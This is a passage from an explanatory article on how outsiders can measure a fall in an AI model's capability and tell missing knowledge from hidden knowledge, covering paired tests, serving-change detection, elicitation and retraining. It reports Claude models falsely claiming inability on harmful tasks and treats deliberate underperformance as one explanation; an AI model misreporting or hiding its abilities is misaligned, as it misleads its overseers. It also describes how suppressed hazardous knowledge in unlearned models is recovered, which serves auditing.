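Several causes can also act at once. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it said it had experimented with selectively reducing the model's cybersecurity abilities during training. It also added safeguards that block some requests. A low cybersecurity score could come from the training, the safeguards or both. If a model was distilled from a teacher model, the teacher's developer may even be the only one who intended to reduce an ability.

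### What each explanation predicts

The explanations do predict different results on other tests. The table's entries for filtering, unlearning and circuit-breaking are based partly on experiments, and most of the others are inferred from how each mechanism works. Circuit-breaking is further training that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes text about a harmful subject.

| Explanation | Refusals | Adjacent domains | Answers with the information supplied | Speed of retraining |
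|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter aimed at the subject | Few, unless trained to refuse | Small fall near the boundary | Nearly normal | Slower |
| Quality filter or synthetic data | Few | Patchy falls, rare facts first | Nearly normal | Slower |
| Refusal training | Many | Some harmless requests refused | Often still refused | Fast |
| Unlearning or circuit-breaking | Few, but wrong or garbled answers | Some fall likely | Poor after circuit-breaking | Fast |
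| Changed default answer or format | Few | Falls wherever the habit matters | Habit may persist | Fast |
| System-level safeguard | Many | Some harmless requests blocked | Often still blocked | Nothing to relearn |
| Altered serving | Few | Falls across many subjects | May still be worse | Nothing to relearn |
| Changed or leaked test | No change | No change on unaffected tests | Normal | Nothing to relearn |
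| Deliberate underperformance | Few | Depends on what the model avoids | May still be wrong | Probably fast |

The rows for the two kinds of filter differ mainly in adjacent domains, where a narrow accident can look the same as a targeted filter. The table is better for telling missing knowledge from hidden knowledge than for finding a motive.

Giving a model the missing information is a good way to distinguish between some explanations for a lower score. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could still answer questions from a supplied abstract, but after the researchers added circuit-breaking, the models did badly even when the abstract contained the answer. A model that fails this way has probably undergone something besides filtering.

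Retraining speed is a less reliable sign of whether a model once had a skill. Rathi and Radford trained filtered and unlearned models on medical text until they matched an unfiltered model. The model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens as the unlearned model, but the one trained with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as many. Marosi and Antal compared chess models that had never had a skill with models that had learned and then lost it. The models that had never had the skill needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to acquire it. For grammatical agreement in 300-million-parameter language models, the ratio ranged from 0.8 to 2.7, so models that had never trained on the skill sometimes needed fewer tokens.

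Even missing knowledge can return quickly. Marosi and Antal also cut text about the programming language Rust to 3% of its usual share in the training data of a 7-billion-parameter model. After they restored the full corpus, the model closed half of its accuracy gap with 2.1% of the tokens that an unfiltered model needed to reach the same accuracy from scratch. So fast relearning alone doesn't prove that a developer hid something.

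Recovery after training on *unrelated* text is stronger evidence, because that text can't teach the missing subject. When O'Brien and colleagues trained their models further on ordinary Wikipedia articles, circuit-breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores on biothreat questions didn't change.

### Updating on the evidence

An observer can combine evidence of this kind using Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior odds of an explanation by how much likelier the evidence is if the explanation is true than if it is false. The numbers in the example below are invented.

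Suppose an observer starts with a 30% probability that a developer deliberately weakened a model's virology, so the odds are 3 to 7. A test then shows that virology scores fell while history scores didn't. If this pattern is four times likelier under deliberate reduction than otherwise, the odds become 12 to 7:

12 / (12 + 7) ≈ 63%.

If the pattern is only 1.5 times likelier, the odds become 4.5 to 7:

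4.5 / (4.5 + 7) ≈ 39%.

The same test result can therefore make deliberate reduction the more likely explanation or leave it much less likely than the alternative, depending on a ratio the observer had to estimate.

That ratio is hard to defend because "not deliberate" covers so many possibilities. Suppose the pattern has a 60% chance of appearing after a deliberate reduction, a 55% chance after a narrow accident such as losing a few medical publishers, and a 5% chance after any broader cause. If narrow accidents make up 20% of the innocent explanations, the pattern's overall chance without deliberate reduction is

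0.2 × 0.55 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.15,

and the ratio is 0.60 / 0.15 = 4. If they make up 70%, the chance rises to 0.40 and the ratio falls to 1.5. Nobody outside the large developers knows how common narrow accidents are. The 60% is also a guess, since most well-documented deliberate removals come from small research models.

More tests help less when their results overlap. Two independent results, each four times as likely if the reduction was deliberate as if it wasn't, would raise the probability of deliberate reduction from 30% to 87%. But two virology exams mostly measure the same loss, and if the second adds nothing new, the probability stays at 63%, the level after the first.

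It also matters how the observer found the fall, because a search across many subjects can turn up falls that are due to chance. If someone compares two equally good models on the 57 subjects of MMLU and flags any fall so large that chance would produce it only 5% of the time, they should expect about three false alarms. If one of those is in virology, it will look like a targeted removal to anyone who doesn't know about the other 56 comparisons.

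A developer's own statement can be much stronger evidence of intent than any of these scores. For example, Anthropic said it had tried to reduce Opus 4.7's cybersecurity abilities, but that statement doesn't show how much the attempt contributed to a low score.

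## How can an outsider show that a capability has fallen?

An outsider has to show that a capability has fallen before they can explain why. Paid access to two versions of a model is enough, as long as both versions answer the same questions under the same conditions.

### Setting up the test

The tester writes a fixed set of questions with known answers and never publishes it, because published questions can leak into the newer version's training data and hide a fall in capability. Even unpublished questions pass through the developer's servers when the tester asks them, so it makes sense to hold some back to confirm the result later.

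Many developers sell access to dated versions of a model, which are supposed to stay fixed, and to a general name that always leads to the newest version. The tester should use the dated versions. If both versions being compared are still available, it is best to send each question to both on the same day, in random order, so that a temporary fault in the service affects them equally. If the developer is about to retire the older version, the tester should save its full answers first, so that anyone can regrade them after outsiders lose access to the model.

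The tester also records the settings for every answer: the standing instructions, the temperature (how randomly the model chooses each token), the reasoning effort, the length limit and any tools. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) that a model's score can vary by 1 to 3 points between runs by chance alone, and that changing the testing software can move it by more than 5. An unrecorded change of software could account for the entire fall in the example below.

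The tester then marks each answer as right, wrong, refused or unusable. An answer is unusable if a separate filter blocked it, if it hit the length limit, or if the grading program couldn't read it, as happened with GPT-4's code in 2023.

### Lost and gained answers

Suppose 1,000 questions go to both versions. The older one gets 70% right and the newer one 66%.

| | Newer version right | Newer version wrong |
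|---|---|---|
| **Older version right** | 610 | 90 |
| **Older version wrong** | 50 | 250 |

The newer version lost 90 answers and gained 50, a net fall of 40, or 4 points. The other 860 questions say nothing about which version is better. If the two were equally good, each of the 140 changed answers would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like a coin toss. The standard test asks how surprising a 90–50 split would then be:

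*z* = (90 − 50) / √(90 + 50) = 40 / 11.8 ≈ 3.4.

The *z* score measures the distance from "no difference" in standard errors, the typical size of a chance fluctuation. Scores beyond 2 in either direction come up by chance about 5% of the time, and scores beyond 3.4 less than once in a thousand comparisons. The standard error of the fall itself is

√(140 − 40²/1,000) / 1,000 ≈ 0.0118, or 1.18 points,

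so the 95% interval is 4 ± 1.96 × 1.18, or roughly 1.7 to 6.3 points.

A tester who had only the two percentages would have to treat them as independent samples. The standard error would then be

√(0.70 × 0.30/1,000 + 0.66 × 0.34/1,000) ≈ 0.0208, or 2.08 points,

which gives a *z* of about 1.9 and an interval that just includes zero. With exactly the same answers, this tester couldn't report a clear fall.

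Pairing helps because much of the luck in a test score comes from which questions happen to be on the test. Two groups of students who sat different exams might differ only because one exam was easier, and the independent formula allows for that. Here both versions sat the same exam. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, writes the relationship as

Var(*A* − *B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2 Cov(*A*, *B*),

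where *A* and *B* are the two scores. The last term grows as the versions agree more about which questions are hard, and successive versions of one model usually agree a lot.

In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) use the same count of losses and gains, known as McNemar's test, to check whether compressing a model has damaged it. They first reran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, changing nothing in some runs and only the hardware or serving software in others. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of its scores still flipped, with no significant loss of accuracy. One compressed version flipped 8.7% of scores and was no worse overall, while another flipped 9.0% and lost 0.79 points, a clearly significant loss under the test. A large number of flipped scores is therefore evidence of decline only if losses outnumber gains.

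Kübler and colleagues say that their tests can confidently detect drops of 0.3%, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. A 70-billion-parameter model answered about 20,000 questions, and the three versions of their test put the probability that chance would produce a drop this large at 2.5%, 4.6% and 7.6%. After a strict correction for running three tests, none of these results would be significant at the usual 5% level.

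A fall in score can come from refusals. Suppose that 45 of the 90 lost answers were refusals and that the older version refused nothing. On the 955 questions that both versions answered, the newer one lost 45 and gained 50, so all of the fall came from refusals. The tester should report the results both with and without the refused questions, because leaving them out can hide a real loss of capability. For example, Rathi and Radford's filtered models often refused health questions that they probably couldn't have answered anyway.

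### How many questions and how many runs

Miller also gives a formula for the number of questions needed:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *v* / *δ*².

*δ* is the smallest fall worth detecting, and *v* is the variance of the difference between the two versions' scores on a question. When each answer is either right or wrong, *v* is close to the share of questions whose result changes, which was 0.14 in the example. The two constants give a 5% rate of false alarms and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of size *δ*. A 3-point fall then takes about 1,200 questions to detect, and a 1-point fall about 11,000. With only 100 questions, the tester can't reliably detect a fall smaller than 10 points.

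Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces the noise. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly, two runs cut the variance of a model's score by a third compared with one run, and four runs cut it by half. No number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Five runs of 1,000 questions therefore give a less precise score than one run of 5,000 different questions, and a tester who treats the two as equivalent will get error bars that are too narrow.

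Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero as a way to remove the randomness with less computation. At that setting, a true-or-false question that the model gets right 60% of the time becomes one it always gets right, and a question it gets right 40% of the time becomes one it always gets wrong. Repeated runs then give the same answers, but the scores are cruder, and the tester is no longer measuring the model as people use it.

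The tester should also group related questions and treat each group as the unit of analysis. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may miss several of its questions. When Miller accounted for this grouping, the standard error tripled. Ten questions about one virus may likewise carry little more information than two or three. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for comparisons that are paired, grouped and corrected for multiple tests, using decades-old statistical methods.

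Error bars can be too small even after this. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. If the standard error here were 50% too small, the true one would be twice as large, and the *z* of 3.4 would fall to 1.7.

The paper checks its procedure by testing a model against itself. If the tester runs the older version twice and the procedure reports a fall, the procedure is faulty. The method the paper adapts also used positive controls, which are changes already known to have an effect. An outsider could use a smaller model from the same developer as a positive control, since a test that can't distinguish it from the larger model is unlikely to detect a smaller difference.

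Under the same method, the tester decides in advance how small a difference counts as no difference. If the tester chose 2 points, the interval of 1.7 to 6.3 would show that the score fell, but not that it fell by more than 2 points. The limit matters more when the test finds no significant fall. On 100 questions, that result is almost no evidence that the ability survived. To claim that it did, the tester needs an interval that lies entirely within the 2-point limit.

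Kübler and colleagues suggest saving money by dropping questions whose result never changes. They ran a 12,032-question set ten times on one model and found 5,604 questions that it always got right or always got wrong. The remaining questions still included 86% to 89% of those whose results changed when they compressed the model. Trimming the test this way is useful for detecting small disturbances, but it is riskier when looking for missing knowledge. Filtering the training data could remove a fact that the older version always got right, and the question about that fact would already have been dropped.

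Running the test is cheap. If two versions of a model each answer 1,000 questions five times, they produce 10,000 answers. With 200 tokens of input and 300 of output per answer, at $3 and $12 per million tokens, the bill is about $42. If the model wrote 5,000 tokens of reasoning per answer, the bill would be about $600. Writing 1,000 good questions in a specialist field will usually cost far more than running the test.

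### Testing fifty subjects at once

As with the 57 MMLU subjects, a search across many subjects will turn up falls that are due to chance. For fifty independent tests at the same 5% threshold, with no real change, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup> ≈ 92%.

The simplest remedy is to name the suspected subject before looking at any results. A tester who checks all fifty subjects can instead divide the 5% threshold by fifty, so that a fall counts only if chance would produce one that large at most once in a thousand tests. For a test that looks only for falls, this raises the required *z* from about 1.6 to 3.1. The 4-point fall in the example would still count, but it was measured on 1,000 questions in one subject. If the same 1,000 questions were spread over fifty subjects, each would have 20, and the test would reliably detect only falls of about 33 points or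 more.

Kübler and colleagues' "max drop" test applies the same idea. It takes the largest *z* among the subjects and uses simulation to work out how large that value would be if nothing had changed. In their experiments with simulated data, this worked best when only one subject had declined, while pooling all the losses and gains worked best when the decline was general. A tester looking for a targeted removal should therefore not rely on the pooled result, because forty-nine unaffected subjects can hide a decline in one.

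An outsider can also search with half of the questions and confirm with the other half. A subject that looked bad by luck in the first half will usually look normal in the second.

### The topical profile

A confirmed fall in virology performance could still be part of a general decline. To check, the tester builds a topical profile by scoring the suspected target, an adjacent domain and a distant one, then comparing the falls. The three rows below are invented, and the first repeats the earlier example. Each domain has 1,000 questions.

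| Domain | Lost | Gained | Fall (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 90 | 50 | 4.0 | 1.7 to 6.3 |
| General biology | 75 | 50 | 2.5 | 0.3 to 4.7 |
| History | 65 | 55 | 1.0 | −1.1 to 3.1 |

The claim that virology fell more than history needs its own test, even if virology appears to have fallen and history doesn't. The difference between the two falls is 3 points, with a standard error of √(1.18² + 1.10²) ≈ 1.6, so *z* is only about 1.9. With twice as many questions in both domains and the same rates of loss and gain, *z* would be about 2.6. A profile across domains needs more data than a single before-and-after comparison because it combines the errors of both falls.

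The domains should also start at similar scores. If the older version got 28% on four-option history questions, its score could fall only 3 points before reaching chance, so an unchanged score would be very weak evidence that the model had kept its ability in history.

Testers can adjust the starting scores by choosing questions, but choosing them based on a model's results can create a false decline. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of getting each question right, and the tester keeps only the questions it got right in one run. On the next run, the same model will score about 70% on them. If the tester uses the first run's perfect score as the baseline, a newer version with the same ability will appear to have fallen by about 30 points. Testers can avoid this by using one run to choose the questions and new runs to score both versions.

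It also helps to divide each domain's questions into common and rare facts. If scores fall only on rare facts, that suggests the newer version was trained on less text about the subject, since filters and dilution tend to remove rare facts first. If scores on common facts fall just as much, the cause is more likely to be refusals or a change in how the model answers, although it could also be unlearning.

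### Comparison with expected ability

Comparing a model with its predecessor can miss a loss of capability, because a new model that is much better in general may still score higher in the target domain. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, seems to be an example. kv.by's *Moonshot AI выпустила ИИ-модель Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that removing cybersecurity data cut the model's score on a company test from 90.5% to 81.0%, still far above its predecessor's 33.3%.

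To detect such a reduction from outside, the tester has to estimate what the model *should* have scored, given its performance on other tests. This is possible because scores on different tests are correlated. Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected public results for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and found that two numbers per model largely determine the rest. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) found that three components accounted for about 97% of the variation, and interpreted them as general ability, reasoning and programming.

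The comparison takes four steps:

1. Score many models from different developers on the target domain and on a range of other tests.
2. Combine the other tests into a general index. The target domain must stay out of it, or a removal would lower the index as well and partly hide itself.
3. Fit a curve that predicts the domain score from the index. An S-shaped curve suits this better than a straight line, because scores level off near chance and near 100%. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes earlier work that found this shape the most accurate for predicting benchmark scores from model scale.
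4. Subtract the predicted score from the real one and compare the gap with the usual scatter of models around the curve.

Suppose an older version scored 60% in virology when the curve predicted 61%. The newer version scores 66%, but its general index has risen enough that the curve predicts 80%. The paired test shows a gain of 6 points, while this comparison shows the newer version 14 points below its predicted score.

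How unusual a 14-point shortfall is depends on how large the prediction errors usually are. Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted hidden scores with a median error of 4.6 points, and did almost as well for newly released models when they knew five of each model's other scores. If the errors followed a bell curve, 90% of them would be within about 11 points and 95% within about 13. A shortfall of 14 points would be unusual but not extraordinary, and one of 6 would be unremarkable. This method is much less sensitive than the paired test, which can detect a difference of 3 or 4 points. Some of the error arises because different people obtained the public scores with different settings, so a tester who runs every model under the same conditions should be able to predict scores more accurately.

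A model can also fall below the curve when nobody has weakened it, most importantly because its rivals may have had special training in the domain, which lifts the curve. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports average scores of 32.2% for Kimi K3 and 76.2% for the leading American models on a test of exploiting software flaws. The gap could reflect data missing from Kimi K3, extra security training for the American models, or their greater general ability. The general index accounts for general ability but can't separate the other two explanations.

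One way to reduce this problem is to refit the curve without the models whose developers advertise strength in the domain, and check whether the shortfall remains. Another is to add a second index for the nearest harmless skill, such as ordinary programming for a cybersecurity test. Comparing the model with the developer's earlier ones also helps. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite an analysis that split benchmark scores into general capability and a remainder specific to each developer, so a developer's models may sit below the curve in a subject for years. A sudden drop from the developer's usual position is better evidence of a change than the position itself.

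The opposite error, missing a filtered model, is harder to notice. The comparison can only show that a model is weak relative to its peers, so if most developers filter virology out of their training data, the curve itself will be low and a filtered model will look normal.

### Checking which model is answering

All of this assumes that the model behind a given name stays the same during the test. A provider may compress a model to save money, or change its software, without telling customers. In an extreme case reported by Kübler and colleagues, a compressed 70-billion-parameter model's score appeared to fall from 57% to 18%. Their results pointed to a bug in the serving software, and the drop was much smaller with different software.

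Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a check that needs only the text of a model's answers. The tester collects about 10 completions, each up to 50 tokens long, for each of 25 prompts, and later collects another batch. The test compares completions of the same prompt position by position and counts the matching tokens. If the model hasn't changed, two completions from different batches should match about as often as two from the same batch. Writing *k* for the number of matches, the distance between batches *A* and *B* is

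average *k* within *A* + average *k* within *B* − 2 × average *k* between *A* and *B*.

To see how large a distance chance would produce, the tester shuffles the completions between the batches many times and recalculates it.

At this sample size, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it detected a typical case of compression or watermarking about three times in four. Gao and colleagues then tried it on 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost at most $1. A closed model has no published weights to compare with, but a tester can compare the service's current output with its earlier output.

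A positive result shows that the output changed, but not that the model got worse. On a set of programming tasks, the distance between two services' outputs explained only about 39% of the variation in the difference in their accuracy.

The test can also miss real changes and flag unchanged models. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that it detected compression of a smaller model less than 20% of the time, and usually close to 5%, no better than its false alarm rate. Differences in serving software could also produce a large distance between two copies of the same model. *DiFR* (2025) describes an alternative that ranks a service's tokens against the probabilities from a trusted copy of the model, but the tester must have such a copy.

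Some services also report log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the most likely next tokens. These carry much more information than the chosen token. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent models the single letter "x" and recorded the log probabilities for one token of output. The values vary even when the model hasn't changed, partly because the servers process several customers' requests together. So the researchers averaged ten samples from each period and tested the difference between periods by shuffling the samples.

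One study compared three methods on 290 slightly altered versions of five open models. The detection score runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect detection. The costs are for one round of sampling every hour for a year.

| Method | One round of sampling | Detection score | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 1 prompt, 1 token of output | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Model equality testing | 25 prompts, 50 tokens each | 0.670 | $146 |
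| Algebra questions from MMLU | 100 questions, 5 tokens each | 0.878 | $332 |

Tracking could detect a single step of further training. The 14 cents pays for one sample an hour, so a tester who needs ten samples taken after a change must wait about ten hours for a full comparison, which is fast enough for most purposes.

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 commercial endpoints (a particular model on a particular provider's service) for more than four months. They detected about 2.2 changes per endpoint per year at one provider, Fireworks, and 0.8 at another, Chutes. The method doesn't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software. It also often isn't available, because it needs log probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them.

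For the rest, a tester can run model equality testing at the start and end of each round of questions, for a dollar or two. If the test flags a change in a model whose dated name has stayed the same, the answers in that round may come from different systems. It is then safest to discard the round and ask both versions the questions again on the same day.

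## How can an outsider tell missing knowledge from hidden knowledge?

After paired tests confirm that a new version of a model does worse on a subject, the tester can check whether the knowledge is still in the weights by trying to bring the score back up. Researchers call this elicitation. Anyone with an ordinary account can do some of this by changing the prompt. Other tests require access to the model's probabilities or weights, or the ability to train it.

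The score a tester elicits from a model is a lower bound on what the model knows. If one prompt raises the score from 30% to 60%, the model has at least the knowledge needed for 60%, as long as the prompt didn't give the answers away. If nothing the tester tries raises the score, either the knowledge is missing or the tester hasn't found a way to elicit it.

Early claims about unlearning did not address the possibility that the knowledge was only hidden. The Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, wrote in its summary of *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced the WMDP questions, that unlearning methods "remove hazardous knowledge from the model altogether". Its evidence was that scores fell to chance and that jailbreaks, prompts written to get past a safeguard, could not draw out the knowledge. Researchers who could inspect the internals of unlearned models or retrain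 them have since found much of the knowledge still there.

### With questions and answers only

The easiest test is to put solved examples before the question. Suppose a model's score on four-option beekeeping questions has dropped from 60% to 31%. The tester adds five solved beekeeping questions to the prompt, none of which gives away the answer to another question, and separately tries five solved history questions in the same format. If the score stays near 31% with the history examples but rises to 57% with the beekeeping ones, the model still had most of the knowledge, because five examples can't teach it hundreds of unrelated facts. If the history examples help just as much, the problem was the format. If neither set helps, the knowledge may be missing, or it may be hidden in a way that a few examples can't undo.

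A model's statement that it can't do something is weak evidence that it can't. In *Won't vs. Can't* (2025), Anthropic reported that when its Claude models were given a harmful version of a task they could otherwise do, they sometimes claimed to lack the ability instead of refusing. A tester can safely avoid this problem by giving the model a harmless version of the same task and grading the attempt.

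Rewording the questions can also reveal knowledge that a model seemed to have lost. Researchers at Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts studied models that seemed, on standard tests, to have forgotten specific information. The results changed when they reworded the questions and used strategic prompts, according to Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026). eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) reports that the information was recovered in up to 84.3% of tests. Because that is the highest figure, it doesn't show how much a typical model or prompt would reveal.

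Choosing the best of many prompts also inflates a score by luck. A model that guesses on 100 four-option questions will average 25%, with a standard error of √(0.25 × 0.75/100) ≈ 4.3 points. If the tester tries 20 wordings and the model's guesses are independent each time, the best score will average about 33%. The tester can avoid this by picking the wording with some of the questions and measuring the score with the others.

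Grading rules can hide knowledge too. In one of its scoring methods, *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) gave any answer in the wrong format a score of 25%, the score expected from guessing. Under that rule, a model that knows every answer but never replies with just a letter gets the same score as one that knows none. Wrong formats accounted for the low scores of some unlearned models in the study. It is better to count such answers separately, as in the paired test.

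An outsider can supply the missing information in the prompt to test whether something stops the model from working on the subject at all. If the model still fails, as O'Brien and colleagues' circuit-broken models did, it probably has a block of some kind. Success makes a block less likely, but it doesn't show that the model lacks the facts, since a model can use a supplied passage whether or not it remembers the contents.

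The tester can learn more by giving a partial hint and accounting for how much it helps. If the hint rules out two of the four options, pure guessing goes from 25% to 50% accuracy. A model that goes from 27% to 65% is using knowledge that its first answers didn't show. That knowledge might have been hidden, or the model might have been choosing one attractive wrong option over the right answer, so the tester should check which wrong answers it chose before the hint.

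If a separate filter blocks the question or the answer, none of these tests can show what the model's weights contain, and the tester learns only about the product.

### With the model's probabilities

A model's written answer doesn't show how likely its other possible answers were. Suppose a model responds to a question with "I don't know" 90% of the time, and gives the right answer a probability of 0.00004 and each wrong answer a probability of 0.00001. The right answer is four times as likely as any wrong one, but an outsider couldn't discover this by repeating the question a reasonable number of times.

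The tester can instead use a version of O'Brien and colleagues' cloze test, scoring each candidate answer *a* to a question *q* by the average log probability of its *n* tokens:

score(*a*) = (1/*n*) × Σ log *p*(token *t* | *q*, earlier tokens of *a*).

Dividing by *n* corrects for length. A tester needs the probability of text they choose, but services that report log probabilities usually report them only for the most likely next tokens, so in practice the method suits models with published weights.

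Some answers get high scores just because their wording is common. Scoring the same answers without the question and subtracting those scores from the originals leaves only what the question contributed. This correction matters for WMDP, where models can pick many of the correct answers from the options alone.

The largest recent use of the method is Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme. They tested 23 publicly released models that various unlearning methods had altered, using the 1,987 cybersecurity questions in WMDP. Some of the models scored close to 25% when asked to pick a letter. Shone and Dunlap then compared the probabilities the models gave to the full text of each answer. In 14 of the 23 models, the right answer still ranked first on most of the questions that the original model had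 answered correctly.

Chance alone would put the right answer first about a quarter of the time, so "most" is a fairly demanding standard. It is even more demanding if some of the original model's correct answers were lucky. A model that has learned 27% of the answers and picks at random on the rest will score about 45%, and four in ten of its correct answers will be luck. A shared tendency to favor common wording would make the standard easier to meet, because unlearning might leave that tendency intact. But it would have to be very strong to explain a majority in 14 models.

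*Prompt Attacks*, by contrast, found that scores based on probabilities largely agreed with the written answers across the eight unlearning methods it covers, which suggests that the models were not simply withholding answers they would otherwise have given. The studies used different models and questions, and the way they scored probabilities may also matter. A model can lose the connection between a question and the letter of its answer while still favouring the right wording. Comparing the probabilities of A, B, C and D would then miss knowledge that comparing the probabilities of the full answers would reveal.

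### Inside the weights

Shone and Dunlap also looked for the changes that had lowered the scores. A language model processes text in a series of layers that all add to one running signal, a long list of numbers. Each neuron makes a simple contribution to it:

signal after = signal before + Σ *a*<sub>*i*</sub> × **w**<sub>*i*</sub>,

where *a*<sub>*i*</sub> is how strongly neuron *i* fires on the current text and **w**<sub>*i*</sub> is a fixed vector that belongs to that neuron. A neuron that fires 50 times harder adds 50 times as much, and can drown out the others without changing any of them.

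This is roughly what the researchers found in the methods that do best on the standard test. Infobae, a Spanish-language news site, reports that certain neurons in these models fire 20 to 100 times more strongly on cybersecurity text than they did before unlearning, but still fire weakly on other text. The extra activity disrupts the calculation of the answer. Shone and Dunlap compare this to a backdoor, a behaviour triggered by a particular kind of input.

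With four other methods (gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR), the model seems to calculate the answer in its middle layers and suppress it shortly before the output. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, these methods increase the activity of neurons that were already active on all text, usually by 3 to 50 times and by hundreds of times with TAR. The damage therefore spreads to other subjects. A topical profile would show a broad decline for these models but a narrow one for the models with a switch, much like the decline from a targeted filter.

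The best evidence that the answers had survived comes from undoing part of the change. Each model has about 460,000 neurons. In several models, restoring a few dozen neurons to their original state returned some suppressed answers to first place, while restoring random neurons did almost nothing. The restored neurons are unlikely to have contained many of the facts themselves, because a companion study by the same programme found that facts are spread across many neurons. For 15 of the 18 facts examined, researchers had to alter between 44 and 273 neurons to delete each one. Most of what the models needed was therefore probably still in place.

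Two other unlearning methods, K-FADE and CUT, shifted their models' internal signal in one consistent direction on cybersecurity questions. 凤凰网 reports that cancelling this shift raised the share of questions on which the right answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. A single direction can't contain the answers to hundreds of different questions, so the knowledge was still in the models and scoring their answers had missed it. The starting figures are below one half, so if they refer to the same questions as the main result, these models were not among the 14. The true number of models hiding knowledge is probably higher.

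Unlearning may so often produce a switch because developers train the model to forget one collection of documents and then test it with questions that those documents may not answer. A method that erased only the facts in the documents would hardly lower the test score, while one that disrupts anything resembling cybersecurity will lower it a great deal. Infobae reports that the researchers similarly think a technique that truly erased the information might do badly on current tests.

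The study covers only public research models, not Anthropic's own products, and it measures whether a model can recognise right answers, not whether it could help anyone carry out an attack. Restoring neurons also requires the weights from before the change, which an outsider has only if the developer released both versions or if someone else altered an open model.

Access to both sets of weights helps a great deal. In another part of the study, an AI auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, tried to identify the hidden behaviour that researchers had trained into each of 58 models. One group gave hints about a secret word but would never say it. The auditor was right 40% of the time when it could see only the models' output, 61% when it could also follow the direction in which training had changed them most, and 75% when it could read their neurons too. The same model also graded the answers, though it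 did so using a description of what each model had actually learned.

### With further training

An outsider can train any model whose weights are public, and some developers let customers train a closed model through a paid service. In a retraining test, the tester trains the model briefly and records how its score changes. The result depends heavily on the text the tester uses.

Results are easiest to interpret when the further training uses text on other subjects. Training on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid O'Brien and colleagues' circuit-breaking. The articles did not teach the biothreat knowledge, so it must have been in those models already. The filtered models' scores stayed flat after the same training, but this alone is weaker evidence that the knowledge is missing, because a more durable block could have survived the training.

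The researchers then trained the filtered models directly on the target subject. The models resisted this training for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, far longer than models with only post-training safeguards. That is a lot of text on one subject, but only about 0.06% of the 550 billion tokens in the original training. This shows that restoring the knowledge required actually teaching it, which a developer with a larger budget could presumably still do.

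Recovery speed alone can mislead a tester. Rathi and Radford's document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as many tokens to recover as the unlearned model, so a tester who had only the filtered model could easily have wrongly concluded that its medical knowledge was hidden. That mistake would have been less likely with the model trained with token removal, which needed 13 times as many tokens as the unlearned one.

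Training a model on a subject can both unblock hidden knowledge and teach the subject afresh, so an apparent recovery may come from the test itself. *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues) raises this objection to much of the literature and shows that some tests put substantial new information into the model.

### Training on some facts and testing on others

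Deeb and Roger designed their test to separate recovery from fresh learning. It works with facts that reveal nothing about one another. The birthdays of 1,000 minor composers would do, since nobody can work out one composer's birthday from another's. The test has four steps:

1. Divide the facts at random into two sets, *T* and *V*.
2. Apply the unlearning method to both sets.
3. Retrain the model on *T* only.
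4. Test it on *V* only.

If the model lost the facts, training it on some of them (*T*) can't bring back the rest (*V*), because *T* doesn't contain the answers to *V*. If unlearning left the facts in place behind a shared block, such as a switch that responds to the whole subject, training on *T* can disable the block and bring back *V* too. Deeb and Roger recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy this way for the unlearning methods they tested.

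The 88% figure overstates the recovery because it includes correct guesses. If the original model scored 60% on four-option questions, 88% of that would be about 53%. A model with no knowledge would score 25% by guessing, which is 42% of the original accuracy. Counting only accuracy above 25%, the recovery is (53 − 25)/(60 − 25), or four fifths. That is still far too much for luck to explain.

An outsider can use the same design without the unlearning step, since the developer's change takes its place. The outsider uses the older version of the model to identify facts that the newer one should be able to recall, then trains the newer version on half of them and tests it on the other half. A large rise in accuracy on the untaught half is strong evidence that the knowledge was hidden.

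Before relying on that rise, the tester has to check that it didn't come from a shortcut. If the longest option is often the right one, as on WMDP's biology questions, retraining could teach the model to prefer long answers and raise its score on *V* by 20 points without recovering any facts. Hiding the answer options would remove most of this problem. The tester can also give the same training to a model that certainly lacks the knowledge, such as one of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, and measure how much its score on *V* rises.

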